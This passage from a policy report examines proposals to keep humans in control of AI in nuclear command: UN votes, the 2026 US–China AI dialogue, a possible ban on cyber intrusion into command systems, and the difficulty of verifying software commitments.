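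Mennesson and Harjani report the objections to the resolution. Russia thought the Assembly should not discuss the subject until the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text ignored the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command, and China objected for similar reasons. Pakistan argued that the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose about them.

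The resolution takes note of the British, French, American and Chinese commitments to human control. The votes against it suggest that the opposing governments are reluctant to let other states define what their promises require. They do not show that these governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons. The United States also complained about "centralized control over a critical technology", but *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) shows that this objection concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general.

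The Assembly put the issue on its agenda again for 2026. In early December 2026, 75 states that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called for full human control and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the group's conference, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu.

### The US–China talks of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calling them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

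By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement "firmly in command".

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites China's official news agency, Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent's version goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional weapons. However, VOA reports that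 no written statement from the talks included it, so officials would have to decide for themselves what counts as "major".

None of these pledges by itself removes a condition for capture. A promise to keep a person in the chain helps only if engineers build a gate that cannot open without that person and commanders give that person the means to use it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature published in *Arms Control Today* in November 2026, argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

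### Could states ban the hacking of nuclear command?

Nuclear-armed states could promise not to conduct cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems. A ban on disruption alone would still allow spying, so a victim would have to guess what an intruder planned to do. A ban on all intrusion would be clearer, since any foreign program in the network would violate it. But governments would lose intelligence that can reassure as well as alarm them, and the United States would have to give up secret efforts to sabotage missiles in countries covered by the ban.

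A ban on all intrusion could also make each remaining intrusion more frightening. Suppose that of every five intrusions a government finds, four are spying and one is preparation for a disarming attack. If a ban stops three of the four spying operations but none of the preparations for attack, the government will find two intrusions instead of five, and the chance that each is preparation for an attack will rise from 20 percent to 50 percent.

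States would also have to agree on whether the ban covers satellites and networks that nuclear and conventional forces share. Attackers could use a published list of protected systems to identify the most important links, but a vague promise would let each side decide for itself which systems were protected. The ban would be easier to follow if nuclear forces had separate networks, so the Pentagon's plans for integration would make compliance harder.

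The ban might still be worth having without reliable enforcement. It would give cautious officials a reason to reject risky operations and the two governments an agreed basis for complaint. They could raise complaints through a communication channel. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the United States and Russia extended their nuclear risk reduction centres to cyber crises in 2013. President Obama used the hotline between the two countries in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. A government can use such a warning to ask for an explanation, but the other side may lie.

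### Why is secret software so hard to verify?

Nuclear arms control has relied on things that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, without taking the missiles apart.

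No comparable measurement exists for a promise about software. A government could show inspectors a harmless program and replace it after they left, which might take only seconds. Showing them the real program could reveal its weaknesses to a rival. The promise is also partly about people, and an inspector might see an officer at a console without learning whether that officer ever rejects its recommendations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons.

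A cryptographic fingerprint could solve a small part of the problem by letting a state prove later that a program is the original. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the entire program. With a sound modern method, nobody knows a practical way to make a different program with the same number. A state could give the number to a rival without revealing the code. In a dispute years later, it could show the program to trusted experts, who could confirm that it was the original. They would still need another way to confirm that the missiles were running it.

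Promises about hardware would be easier to check than promises about code. If a state agreed to keep a physical gap between its warning programs and its launch equipment, or to install a switch that only a person could turn, inspectors could look for it. They might choose a few sites at random, as they have done for missiles. They could miss a hidden connection, and many governments would refuse to let them near the equipment. But a hidden cable is a physical object that inspectors could find, and hiding one at every site is harder than changing a program.

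Other proposals rely on regular disclosure. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to tell a standing group of government experts about the AI tools they use in nuclear command and what they have done to limit the risks. In September he also called for independent audits. Domestic auditors could examine secret code closed to foreign inspectors, as the US Government Accountability Office already does for some weapons programmes. Their findings might improve the system but not convince a rival state, which would have to trust both the auditors and the government that published their report.

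The US–China dialogue has no arrangements for verification or enforcement, so War on the Rocks treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to reduce misunderstanding, rather than as arms control. States can easily abandon such measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. But a state that stops reporting, or refuses a visit it used to allow, gives its rivals some warning that its behaviour has changed.
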